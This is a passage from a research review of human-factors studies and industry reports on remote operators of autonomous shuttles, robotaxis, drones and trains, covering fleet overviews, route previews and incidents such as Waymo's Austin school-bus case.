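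According to the paper's own figures, participants were less satisfied with two requests than with one. The average score was −0.86 for one request and 0.47 for two and, as the researchers used the scale, lower scores meant greater satisfaction. The researchers nevertheless conclude that participants were most satisfied with two requests, which would fit the finding that three vehicles are too few to watch.

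The eye-tracking results are more useful for designing overviews. When there were several requests, participants spent somewhat more than 60% of their viewing time on the vehicle they were controlling, around 30% on the second open vehicle, and only a few per cent on the list of waiting requests. The list had at most four items and needed little study, so participants might spend more time looking at a real queue. But people who are busy with one vehicle may hardly look at information about the rest, even when it is right beside the video.

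The ROADS researchers left out overview maps, but suggest showing a map of the vehicles when no request is active. The map would then not compete with the video, but the operator would have no overview while choosing a detour.

The researchers did not measure felt control either. Laboratory work on automation suggests that people should feel less control when they pick a suggested path than when they draw one, yet these participants preferred picking and were most successful with it. If this prediction holds, the method that worked best for guiding the vehicles would also give operators the least sense of control. The usability questionnaire included the statement "I felt very confident using the system", but a person can be confident with a system that leaves them little to decide.

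### Choosing a detour under mental load

*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* describes the experiment most similar to the case of the shuttle at the roadblock. Its 34 participants had the engineering qualifications that German law requires of a technical supervisor, though most had never used a highly automated vehicle. They sat at a working prototype of the German Aerospace Center's seven-screen workstation, which showed a map of the surrounding vehicles and the state of the fleet. In three tasks, they chose an alternative route for a vehicle that had met a closed road, cleared a vehicle to drive through a puddle, and set waypoints around a parked car.

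The researchers varied how much else participants had on their minds. In some trials, a tablet read out a digit every five seconds, and participants had to say whether it matched the previous digit (the easier version) or the one before that (the harder version). This stood in for other duties, such as helping a second vehicle. These are the average results for the rerouting task:

| | No extra task | Easier memory task | Harder memory task |
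|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to accept the request | 6.36 | 6.30 | 5.92 |
| Seconds from acceptance to completion | 46.29 | 45.32 | 54.05 |
| Self-rated situation awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.42 | 7.15 | 5.89 |
| Workload (1 to 21) | 6.57 | 8.81 | 10.55 |

Across all three tasks, participants took 6.78 seconds longer to finish with the harder memory task than with the easier one (p < 0.001). Completion times with either memory task did not differ significantly from those without one. Everyone first did the driving tasks without a memory task, so they had more practice by the time they also had to remember digits. The extra load may therefore slow participants more than these times indicate.

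The fall in situation awareness is less informative than it looks. The questionnaire calculates its score from three ratings:

score = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

A memory task raises the demand on attention almost by definition, so a participant who understood the road closure as well as before would still get a lower score. To test whether load reduces understanding, researchers would need to pause the simulation and ask factual questions, such as where the nearest other shuttle was.

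The researchers advise against giving remote operators extra duties such as dispatching. Their evidence supports caution about extra tasks, but a fleet overview isn't necessarily an extra task. The digits were unrelated to the vehicles, whereas the position of the next shuttle can affect the choice of detour. An overview might add load if the operator has to keep watching it, but it might save effort if the operator would otherwise have to work out the same information from several screens.

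They also credit the workstation's good usability score, 76.25 out of 100, partly to its lack of unnecessary information. Participants used only one version, so nobody knows whether they would have rated one that showed more or less information differently. The experiment also measured how long participants took to choose a route, but not how good the choice was. If a route-impact display led people to think for ten seconds longer and pick a better detour, the results would show the delay but not the improvement.

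### Watching screens and wearing headsets

In *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues (2023) copied a control station that the car-parts company Valeo uses for four vehicles. A large screen at the top showed each vehicle's location on a separate map, and the screens below showed sensor data and camera feeds. The researchers then rebuilt the station in virtual reality to see whether a headset could replace it.

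In their first study, 16 people watched for changes such as a nearly empty battery, a frozen camera picture or heavy traffic on a vehicle's planned route. They had to ignore similar changes that didn't matter, such as heavy traffic on a street no vehicle would use. Each trial lasted 15 minutes and contained 18 relevant alerts, each visible for five seconds. In half of the trials, participants also drove a simulated vehicle.

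People missed 25% of the relevant alerts when they were only monitoring and 51.7%, or about nine of the 18, when they also had to drive. The difference held for both the physical station and the headset. Six participants said they felt unsafe or insecure doing both jobs. Average reaction times hardly changed, but they include only the alerts people caught. Kalamkar and colleagues advise against giving one person both jobs at the same time.

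The miss rates would probably be lower in a real control centre, where software could detect a low battery and keep the warning on the screen until somebody dealt with it. The increase is more informative, because participants could see the fleet information throughout but missed more than half of what mattered in it once they had to attend to one vehicle. Adding a fleet overview to a remote driver's desk would therefore not ensure that the driver had time to look at it.

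Six of the study's participants thought they performed better or concentrated more in the headset because it shut out the room. As a group, however, participants missed 42.2% of alerts in the headset and 34.5% at the physical station. The six may have been exceptions, since the paper doesn't compare their remarks with their individual scores.

For the second study, Kalamkar and colleagues redesigned the layout for monitoring alone. They put everything on one 56-inch screen within easy view, enlarged the camera pictures and shrank the maps. Six people had complained of neck strain from looking up at the original map screen. Among 20 participants, the new physical layout shortened reaction times by 10.4% compared with the original but had no significant effect on the number of missed alerts (p = 0.647). Seven participants said they could focus better with the original, which grouped maps, sensor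 data and cameras separately.

This experiment comes closer than the others to altering a fleet overview and measuring the result. But both layouts contained the maps, and the researchers changed the size, position and grouping of nearly everything at once. The improvement might have come from smaller maps, larger camera pictures or less head movement.

In the third study, half of the 24 participants preferred a newer headset to the physical screen, and 41.7% preferred the screen. Reaction times were nearly the same, at 2.75 and 2.72 seconds, but participants reported less workload and much less sickness with the physical screen. Participants did not reliably prefer the display that was easiest on them, which is a reason to be careful when interpreting requests for maps and fleet views in interview studies.

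### No trial with the overview switched off

The outcomes that these researchers measured are useful, but felt control is not among them.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* | Number of vehicles | Monitoring performance, decisions, situation awareness, workload |
| Bogg and Birrell | One expected alert | Interventions |
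| *Introducing ROADS* | Guidance method, number of requests | Missed requests, waiting time, lane position, eye movements, workload, usability, acceptance |
| *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* | Type of incident, extra memory task | Speed, memory-task accuracy, self-rated situation awareness, workload, usability, acceptance |
| Kalamkar and colleagues | Headset or screens, layout, added driving task | Missed alerts, reaction time, errors, workload, usability, sickness |

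There appears to be no published experiment in which operators of autonomous road vehicles handled the same incidents with and without a fleet overview, or with and without a preview of the arrival time after a reroute. Recent work has addressed other questions. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), researchers at Cranfield University had 18 people report hazards around a single simulated car or drone while wearing a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was.

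The missing experiment would need little new equipment. The German Aerospace Center's workstation already has a separate map screen and a rerouting task, so researchers could turn the screen off in half of the trials and ask participants after each trial how much control they felt they had. If each participant tried both versions, 24 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.3, which could still matter in a job that people do all day, would take about 90 participants.

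They would also need incidents in which the rest of the fleet matters. In the Coventry experiment, each vehicle was a separate video, so nothing a participant did for one could delay another. At the German Aerospace Center, participants solved one vehicle's problem at a time. An overview can add little to such tasks, so a trial that compared them with and without one could find no benefit even if an overview would help on a real shuttle line. The Scania simulation, where holding one truck changed the gaps to the others, would be a fairer test. For the shuttle at the roadblock, the scenario should include the next shuttle on the same street and the three people at the skipped stop, and the correct decision should depend on them.

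## Experiments on overviews and previews in drone and rail control

Researchers have compared the same remote-operation job with and without a preview for drones, but not yet for road vehicles. The scheduling problem is similar in both, because one person supervises several vehicles that steer themselves, and changing one vehicle's timetable can delay its later tasks or leave the person with two urgent jobs at once. Train dispatchers face a more constrained version, because a late train can occupy track that another train needs. The drone experiments and related work on automated advice measured decisions, workload and sometimes trust, but not felt control, so they can show whether a preview improves supervision but not what part that feeling plays.

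### Four drones and one operator

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe a simulation in which one person supervises four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones fly their own routes. The operator fires at each target within a set time window, changes routes when new threats appear, and answers questions by chat.

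A drone that is running late will miss its target unless the operator intervenes. A "conflict", in which two drones will need the operator at the same time, is less serious. In either case, the operator can ask a simulated commander to postpone a target. The commander almost always grants requests made 15 minutes ahead but never grants last-minute ones. A postponement can make the drone late for its next targets or create a new conflict, much as a shuttle's detour can help its passengers but harm people waiting further along the route.

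Twelve people with drone, military or pilot experience trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then flew two half-hour missions, one with 7 unplanned events and one with 13. Each person used one of four aids.

| Aid | What the operator had |
|---|---|
| Manual | A text table of targets, time windows and expected arrival times |
| Passive | A colour-coded timeline of the next 15 minutes |
| Active | The timeline, with predicted conflicts highlighted and a suggestion of which target to postpone |
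| Super-active | The timeline, with automatic firing unless the operator vetoed it |

### The aid that lowered performance

In *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* (Cummings and Brzezinski, 2010), people did about equally well with all four aids in the quieter mission. In the busier one, those with the active aid scored lower than everyone else, including the people who had only a text table. People with the active aid also asked for more than twice as many postponements as those without automated support.

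Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, blame the design of the aid. It highlighted conflicts by dimming the rest of the timeline, so operators tried to remove every conflict they could see. Predictions for the next five minutes were usually right and those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less reliable, but the aid highlighted both in the same way. It also suggested a target to postpone without showing how that would affect the rest of the schedule. Each request to postpone took time, and operators relied more on the highlighted parts of the screen as they became busier. They overlooked late arrivals, which the timeline showed much less prominently.

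With only three people per aid, one participant who was unusually keen on postponements could have produced much of the difference. Across both missions, the effect of the aid on performance fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.076). So did the higher number of requests with the active aid in the busier mission (p = 0.065), although Cummings and Mitchell call it significant. The explanation also came after the results, but it is plausible and would apply to a fleet overview that highlights every predicted gap between shuttles. An operator might hold one vehicle after another to close gaps that would have closed by themselves, and miss a shuttle that has stopped.

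In total, participants fired on eight targets that they should have left alone, seven of them in the busier mission. These errors were more common with the super-active aid and the text table than with the passive or active aid. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that people using the super-active aid had become complacent about its automatic firing, but that can't explain the higher number of errors with the text table, where people fired every weapon themselves. The differences were not statistically significant and, with so few errors, may be due to chance.

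The researchers also examined two overloaded operators in detail. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six targets. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that trying to watch the whole fleet can leave an operator less able to help any one vehicle. A shuttle operator is less free to ignore half the fleet, because the shuttles may be carrying passengers.

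### Previews for one drone or for all four

For the next experiment, the researchers toned down the highlighting and added a preview. Beside each drone's timeline was a small grey rectangle where triangles appeared when the schedule had problems, on the left for late arrivals and on the right for conflicts. Each triangle's position showed the priority of the targets, and its height showed how many targets were involved. If the operator ticked a target, yellow triangles showed the problems that postponing it could cause.

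There were two versions. In the local version, ticking a target showed the consequences for that drone alone. In the "quasi-global" version, it showed the consequences for all four. Fifteen students and young professionals, about five per display, used one of these or the timeline by itself. Cummings and Brzezinski report these comparisons:

| Comparison | Performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
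| Local preview against timeline only | Better (p = 0.009) | Better (p = 0.004) |
| Local preview against quasi-global preview | Better (p = 0.004) | Better (p = 0.013) |
| Quasi-global preview against timeline only | No clear difference (p = 0.903) | No clear difference (p = 0.775) |

The local preview improved situation awareness most in the busier mission. It did not detectably increase workload, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire and by how quickly people answered chat questions. People with the quasi-global preview rated their workload somewhat higher than those with the local one (p = 0.052).

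The two outcomes in the table, situation awareness and performance, partly overlap. The researchers inferred situation awareness from missed targets, flights into threat areas, needless waiting and replanning tasks completed, and several of these also affected the performance score. The score also included a penalty for excessive postponement requests, so the lower scores of people who made more requests (r = −0.581) partly reflect how the score was calculated. The advantage of the local preview remained when the researchers adjusted for the number of requests, which did not differ significantly between displays.

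The two previews differed in more than scope, so the result doesn't show that operators should not see how a change affects the rest of the fleet. With the local preview, people could tick a target for each of two conflicting drones and compare the results side by side. The quasi-global one added the effects of several ticks together, so people had to tick and untick a target to compare postponing it with leaving it alone. Cummings and colleagues counted an average of 18.2 such switches with the quasi-global preview and 8.7 with the local one. People using the quasi-global preview also had to check more of the screen. Each drone's shape could grow six triangles (three priorities for each of two problems), so one tick could affect 24 triangles instead of six.

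The experiment therefore shows that people struggled to combine the consequences for four vehicles themselves, but it did not test a display that combines them automatically. For the shuttle at the roadblock, software could add up the passenger-minutes across several vehicles and show one total for waiting and another for rerouting. The operator would then see the fleet-wide consequences without having to interpret four diagrams.

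Removing information did not help either. The researchers also built a simpler display, BarVis, which showed only late arrivals, because the best performers had concentrated on those. Cummings and Brzezinski report that people did better with the local version of the original preview. Showing conflicts apparently helped, as long as they did not dominate the screen.

### Replanning trains on a graph

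STEG, a train control system associated with research at Uppsala University in Sweden, lets dispatchers replan traffic and see later conflicts on a time-distance graph that shows each train as a sloping line. On a single track, a plan works only if the lines of two trains travelling in opposite directions cross at a station where one can pass the other.

An invented example shows what the dispatcher gains. Stations A, B and C lie from west to east on a single track, ten minutes apart, and trains can pass each other at all three. An eastbound train is due to pass one westbound train at B at 10:00 and another at C at 10:10, but it is ready to leave A eight minutes late. The dispatcher can keep both meeting places and make each westbound train wait, or hold the eastbound train at A until the first westbound train arrives there at 10:10. In the second case, the eastbound train reaches B at 10:20,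 at the same time as the second westbound train.

| Delay in minutes | Keep the meetings at B and C | Hold the eastbound train at A |
|---|---|---|
| Eastbound train | 8 | 20 |
| First westbound train | 8 | 0 |
| Total for these two trains | 16 | 20 |
| Second westbound train | 8 | 0 |
| Total for all three trains | 24 | 20 |

A dispatcher who considers only the first meeting would keep the plan, but holding the eastbound train is better once the second westbound train is included. The choice reverses for the same reason as it did for the shuttle, when the calculation included its next trip. The dispatcher can see both meetings together on the graph.

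For the same reason, the drone results don't count against such a graph. The quasi-global preview spread its consequences over four separate shapes, whereas the graph puts every train on the same scales, so the dispatcher can follow one line and see where it crosses the others. That is a reason to expect the graph to help, but researchers would still need to test whether dispatchers make better decisions or feel more in control with it. They could do this by giving dispatchers the same late trains with and without the later conflicts on display.

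### Adding reasons, forecasts and doubts

In the drone previews, the operator proposed a change and the software showed its effects. Often the software makes the proposal instead. "Agent transparency" means showing people what an automated system intends, why, and what it expects to happen. Many experiments build up the display in steps, starting with the plan, then adding reasons, and then projected outcomes or uncertainty.

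Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five studies of this kind for Australia's defence research agency. In one, by Mercado and colleagues, participants directed unmanned vehicles and chose between a system's preferred plan and its alternative. The fullest display added uncertainty, such as a note that the effect of fog on speed was unknown. It didn't add projected outcomes. According to Bhaskara's account, people judged the advice as follows (the top row is worked out from the reported increases):

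| Display | Accepted good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Both columns rise, so people became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more willing to agree. Calculated from these averages, d′ rises from about 0.8 to 1.6 to 2.1. Neither response time nor workload differed between displays.

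Showing uncertainty helped mainly by getting people to reject bad advice. In the roadblock example, a warning that the 0.7 probability came from only ten closures might have the same effect. But Mercado and colleagues always kept the supporting information accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. An operator whose display shows an outdated waiting time would be checking the recommendation against wrong information.

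The other studies in the review involved routes more directly, and their results were less encouraging. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a military convoy through a simulated city while software recommended route changes. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason, such as dense fog, and some saw both the reason and how old the report was. Participants who saw the reason without its age wrongly accepted the fewest recommendations. Those who also saw the age did no better than those who saw only the recommendation.

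This raises doubts about putting a time stamp beside a vehicle's icon. The age of a report is useful only if the reader knows what it implies. An hour-old report of fog may no longer be true, and the convoy display left people to guess whether it was. A time stamp on a shuttle's position is easier to interpret, because a position several minutes old on a screen that normally updates every few seconds suggests a lost connection.

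Participants gave the convoy display that showed only the reason lower usability scores than either of the others, although they made the fewest wrong acceptances with it. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports a similar split for an interface for managing unmanned vehicles. When the interface showed uncertainty, performance rose but usability appeared to fall.

Wright and colleagues also tested something close to a route-impact display. Participants chose one of three routes for a team of soldiers, and the fullest display added a graph forecasting how each choice would affect the resources needed for the whole mission. In the second of two experiments, people used less fuel when they saw reasons for the system's assessment than when they saw only basic route information. People who also saw the forecast used more fuel than those who saw the reasons without it, but less than those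 with the basic display, so the forecast seems to have undone part of the benefit of the reasons. Battery use did not differ. People also spent longer at each checkpoint with either of the fuller displays than with the basic one.

Forecasts did better in the one study that tested situation awareness. Selkowitz and colleagues paused a simulation of a robot travelling with a squad and questioned participants about it. People who saw projected outcomes anticipated the robot's future better than those who saw only its reasons. When the display also showed uncertainty, the advantage was no longer detectable, the opposite of uncertainty's effect on Mercado's participants. The tasks and graphics differed so much that it is hard to say why, but a sentence about fog may be easier to reason with than a half-transparent block on a resource gauge, which adds another symbol to decode.

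### Agreeing too readily

Later reviews are more positive on the whole. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments and judged the effect on situation awareness and performance promising, with no added workload. They limit this conclusion to people who respond to a system's proposals or supervise it, so it doesn't cover people who only watch, as a dispatcher with a fleet overview may do for much of the day. None of the experiments came from railways or shipping. Nine were military, and the rest came from civil defence, aviation, cars, nuclear power and robotics.

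*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency, such as explaining the advice, usually helps people use it accurately, but that some studies found no benefit and others found worse decisions because people became biased towards agreeing with the advice.

In the first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), 73 students had up to 24 seconds to choose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission. Software recommended one and was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the software gave to speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle, so an attentive person could spot an omission or a miscalculation.

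With the fuller display, students accepted good advice 92% of the time, up from 88%. They did not get better at rejecting bad advice, which they did numerically best with the basic display. Overall, they were more inclined to agree with the advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

Accepting advice more often helps when most of it is good. In 100 missions with this software, accepting good advice four percentage points more often produces 3.2 more correct decisions. Only 20 of the recommendations are wrong, so operators would have to reject bad advice 16 percentage points less often to cancel that gain. But if accepting a bad detour does five times as much harm as rejecting a good one, a drop of just over three points would cancel it.

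Tatasciore and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people would do better if they could choose when to see the fuller display. Having the choice made no difference to accuracy. Students asked for the display on 39% of missions, mostly those they had rated as harder, and 12 of the 73 never asked for it. The students rated their workload higher when they had the choice. A route-impact display that opens only when the operator touches a button might go unused in the same way, although an operator at a roadblock has a more obvious reason to open it than a student on the fortieth mission.

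A second experiment, with 88 students, showed each display in a separate block so that participants could get used to it. The fuller display again did not make decisions more accurate, though it made them faster across the two experiments. But when the researchers combined all their experiments with this type of task, fuller displays improved accuracy, sped up decisions, reduced perceived workload and raised trust. The combined result deserves more weight than any single experiment, but it comes from one research group and covers only one kind of choice.

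The kind of information may matter more than the amount. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* reports the finding stated in its title. In the laboratory experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues, showing a system's confidence strengthened people's sense of agency. The tasks were different and the measure of agency is open to dispute, but if both results hold, a confidence figure could make operators feel more in control without helping them decide. An operator can do little with "80% confident" except trust it more or less, but can check a statement such as "the police expect to reopen the street at 10:20" and notice when it stops being true.

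### What carries over to roads

The simulated drones flew in largely empty skies. Their schedules clashed mainly because one person had to manage them all, so a preview limited to one drone could leave out the others without much harm. Shuttles on a line share a street and a supply of passengers as well as an operator. A preview limited to one shuttle would leave out the three people at the skipped stop and the next shuttle, which might have no room for them. The drone result is therefore a poor guide to how much of the fleet a preview should cover. The difficulty people had in piecing together consequences from several places is more likely to apply to shuttles, because it has little to do with the type of vehicle.

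A rail dispatcher's plan contains almost everything that moves on the track, so a graph can show most later conflicts. A shuttle operator's system has data on its own fleet but not on the private cars that will follow a shuttle down a side street during a detour. A similar graph for shuttles would draw their lines as neatly as those of trains, but the detour section would be much less certain than it looked.

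Time pressure also differs. The drone missions ran about four times faster than real time and had 13 unplanned events in half an hour. That is an average of one every 2 minutes and 18 seconds, though they often came in clusters. Drones keep flying while the operator thinks, but a shuttle at a roadblock has already stopped, so its operator usually has a few more seconds to read a preview, unless the shuttle is blocking a junction or another vehicle needs help. The aids made little difference in the quieter drone mission. If the same is true of shuttles, a trial on an ordinary afternoon could show that an overview is harmless without showing whether it helps when a burst water main stops six vehicles at once.

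Most participants in the drone-scheduling and vehicle-selection experiments had at most a few hours of training. Transit dispatchers with years of practice might be able to read a crowded display that these beginners could not, and might already know when to stop adjusting a schedule. There is a hint of this in Tatasciore's first experiment, where the fuller display significantly improved the acceptance of good advice among students who used the displays in the second half of the session, but not among those who used them in the first half. But practice can also teach people to agree without looking, and two and a half hours is too short to show which effect would be stronger.

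Operators' authority may be the difference that designers most easily overlook. The drone operators could change a route themselves but had to ask a commander to postpone a target, and it was the requests that became excessive. A remote operator who must ask a dispatcher for a detour is in a similar position, and a screen full of predicted delays could lead the operator to send the dispatcher a stream of requests. An operator who can order the detour directly avoids that problem, but the shuttle may still not carry out the order. If the preview is calculated before the vehicle has checked the route, it could show a two-minute saving for a detour that the vehicle will not drive.

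## Remote supervision in working robotaxi and trucking services

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote operators do. Aurora runs driverless trucks, while May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox work mainly on cars and shuttles. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office, draws on their replies. Markey suspected that self-driving cars relied on people more than the public knew, so each company had a reason to understate its operators' role. The replies are therefore better evidence of what the companies' rules allow than of what happens on a shift.

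### What operators may do

All seven companies describe some form of remote assistance, but only Tesla also describes remote driving in service.

| Company | What operators can suggest | Whether they can move the vehicle | What the vehicle can do with their input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answers to the car's questions, paths around obstacles | Not in normal service; has a 2 mph tool for leaving a fast road, unused outside training as of February 2026 | Reject it |
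| Tesla | Advice, a different path, a new destination or waypoint | Short nudges forwards or backwards; direct driving as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Withhold direct control, restrict some functions |
| Aurora | Information or advice, for example at an unusual road closure | No | Act on it only if there is a safe way to do so |
| May Mobility | Approval of the vehicle's proposal, or another driving choice | No | Reject, adjust or delay it |
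| Zoox | An assessment of the scene, a path to follow | No | Determine whether and how to act on it |

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens the work to a dispatcher advising a human truck driver. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow a flight from start to finish, while its agents answer one request and then move on to another vehicle. Aurora and Waymo nonetheless describe much the same job.

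Tesla's operators have the most actual control. According to Tesla's letter, they may drive a car directly only after trying everything else, to get it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. This control carries risks, and Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla has reported a crash to US regulators as a remote operator collision.

Waymo's 2 mph tool is harder to classify as assistance or driving. With it, an agent would prompt a stopped car to creep forward at a fixed steering angle until it was out of the traffic lane. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, the classification depends on which part of the car's system receives the prompt, which Waymo doesn't specify.

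Remote operators can take some actions, such as calling 911, whether or not the vehicle accepts their directions. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator.

Operators can find it hard to see what effect they have had because the vehicle can reject their input. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delays following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter the path. An agent who hasn't noticed the cyclist might think the suggestion has failed. Waymo also reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. An agent who replies just as the car moves off may not know whether the reply made any difference. Under Wegner's theory, the agent would feel less in control because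 the car's own decision is an obvious alternative cause.

### Seventy agents and three thousand vehicles

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time and a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, far more than the five to seven that people monitored best in the Coventry experiment. About half of the agents were in the United States and half in the Philippines.

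Agents wait in a shared pool until software matches a request with an agent certified to handle it, so no agent watches 43 vehicles. Most exchanges last only seconds. The fleet also includes cars that are parked or charging, and the 70 agents include a specialist team that deals with collisions, police and towing.

Waymo's weekly totals give a better idea of the scale. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, during which the cars drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides. For each hour of an agent's time, the fleet therefore covers at least 340 miles and completes at least 34 rides. To work out how busy the agents are, one would also need to know how many requests they handle and how long each takes:

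average number of busy agents = requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

Suppose 2,000 cars are on the road and each request takes an agent half a minute. If each car sends two requests an hour, about 33 agents are busy on average. If each sends eight, the work would need 133 agents, nearly twice as many as are on duty, even though the ratio of vehicles to agents is the same.

In March, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) repeated Waymo's figures but described 70 as the number of operators the company employs. Keeping 70 people on duty at all times takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week. By October, Waymo reportedly planned to quintuple its fleet to 20,000, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That implies it had about 4,000 vehicles at the time. At February's ratio, 20,000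 vehicles would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo may need fewer if the number of requests per mile keeps falling, as it expects.

Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's operators work less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Both shifts are far longer than the 15-minute trials in Coventry.

### What is public about the screens

Motional's letter describes a choice much like the one at the roadblock. When a car meets an unusual obstruction at a pick-up point, it sends the agent some context and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get past the obstruction instead of waiting for traffic to clear. Motional doesn't mention estimates of how long each option would take.

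Zoox's operators can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see its planned actions. Tesla's operators monitor a queue of requests and can change a car's destination or waypoints. They can connect only to a car the software assigns them, so they can't look over the whole fleet and choose a vehicle, as RO11 preferred to do in Tener and Lanir's study.

None of the seven letters describes a fleet map or a display of how a reroute would change the arrival time. The companies may still have both. Markey asked mainly about safety, staffing and security, so they had no particular reason to mention such displays. Motional had already described a large fleet-status screen in its Las Vegas command centre. Zoox states that its remote team monitors the fleet, but also that operators play no part until a car requests help, so it is unclear who does the monitoring and what they look at.

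Companies also differ in how much of the cabin an operator can see. Motional's agents have no access to interior cameras or sound, while Waymo's agents sometimes check whether a car is occupied or clean. Motional's restriction protects passengers' privacy, but its agents lack the view of boarding passengers that some Coventry participants wanted.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often operators intervene. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not very informative because its cars resolve most of them alone. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would exclude requests the cars resolved themselves. Waymo withheld that figure too, along with the number of vehicles per operator and its internal procedures, citing commercial secrecy.

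Motional gave a partial answer, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. Motional presents this as progress, and it may be, but the total number of interactions is unknown. The share would fall this much if interactions about obstacles dropped by more than 99% while other kinds stayed constant, but it could also fall because other kinds became much more common. Without the totals, outsiders can't tell how much time an operator has to study a display, or how many interventions were unnecessary.

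The letters contain nothing about how much control operators feel they have. Waymo assesses its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional assesses its agents on whether they complete a request and how quickly. An agent's performance on these measures may not reflect how much control the agent feels. Measuring handling time might also discourage agents from studying a map of the fleet, even if they found it reassuring.

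### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, as did the vehicle behind it. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

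The car's ability to reject advice didn't prevent this. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect something in the way. Here, the question was about a fact that the car's software had not determined with confidence, so the software may have had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That doubt is well founded for questions of fact, but the case is weaker evidence about suggested paths.

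Markey's office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence or was looking at delayed video. A missing US licence is an unlikely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and Waymo requires all its agents to hold a licence. Delay is possible, but Waymo's median one-way delay to its US centres is 150 milliseconds, which would hardly matter with a stationary bus. The wording of the agent's prompt may have contributed, because it combined two questions, and "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

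The agent might have looked again after seeing a note that school buses load on that street at that time, or that Waymo cars had already passed stopped buses in Austin. A fleet overview would not have helped, since the positions of other Waymo cars don't show whether a bus's lights are on.

The agent briefly had a great deal of actual control, because the car moved off after a one-word answer. The NTSB's account doesn't include the agent's description of the event. The agent, who was answering one question among many, may not have felt that they were sending a car past a school bus.

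The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't give a probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that investigators also began looking into a similar incident in Austin on 25 March. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether an earlier software fix had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

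Remote agents may not have been involved in those other incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software fault that could make a car that had stopped for a school bus start moving again while the bus's signals were still on. The Oltorf Street case shows that an operator's wrong answer can lead to the same result, but not how often that happens.

### The San Francisco power cut

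On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog.

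Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first would not give regulators the number of cars that had stalled during the blackout. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed how often its cars had stopped. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles had been in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Some traffic signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 pm, when requests to remote agents rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

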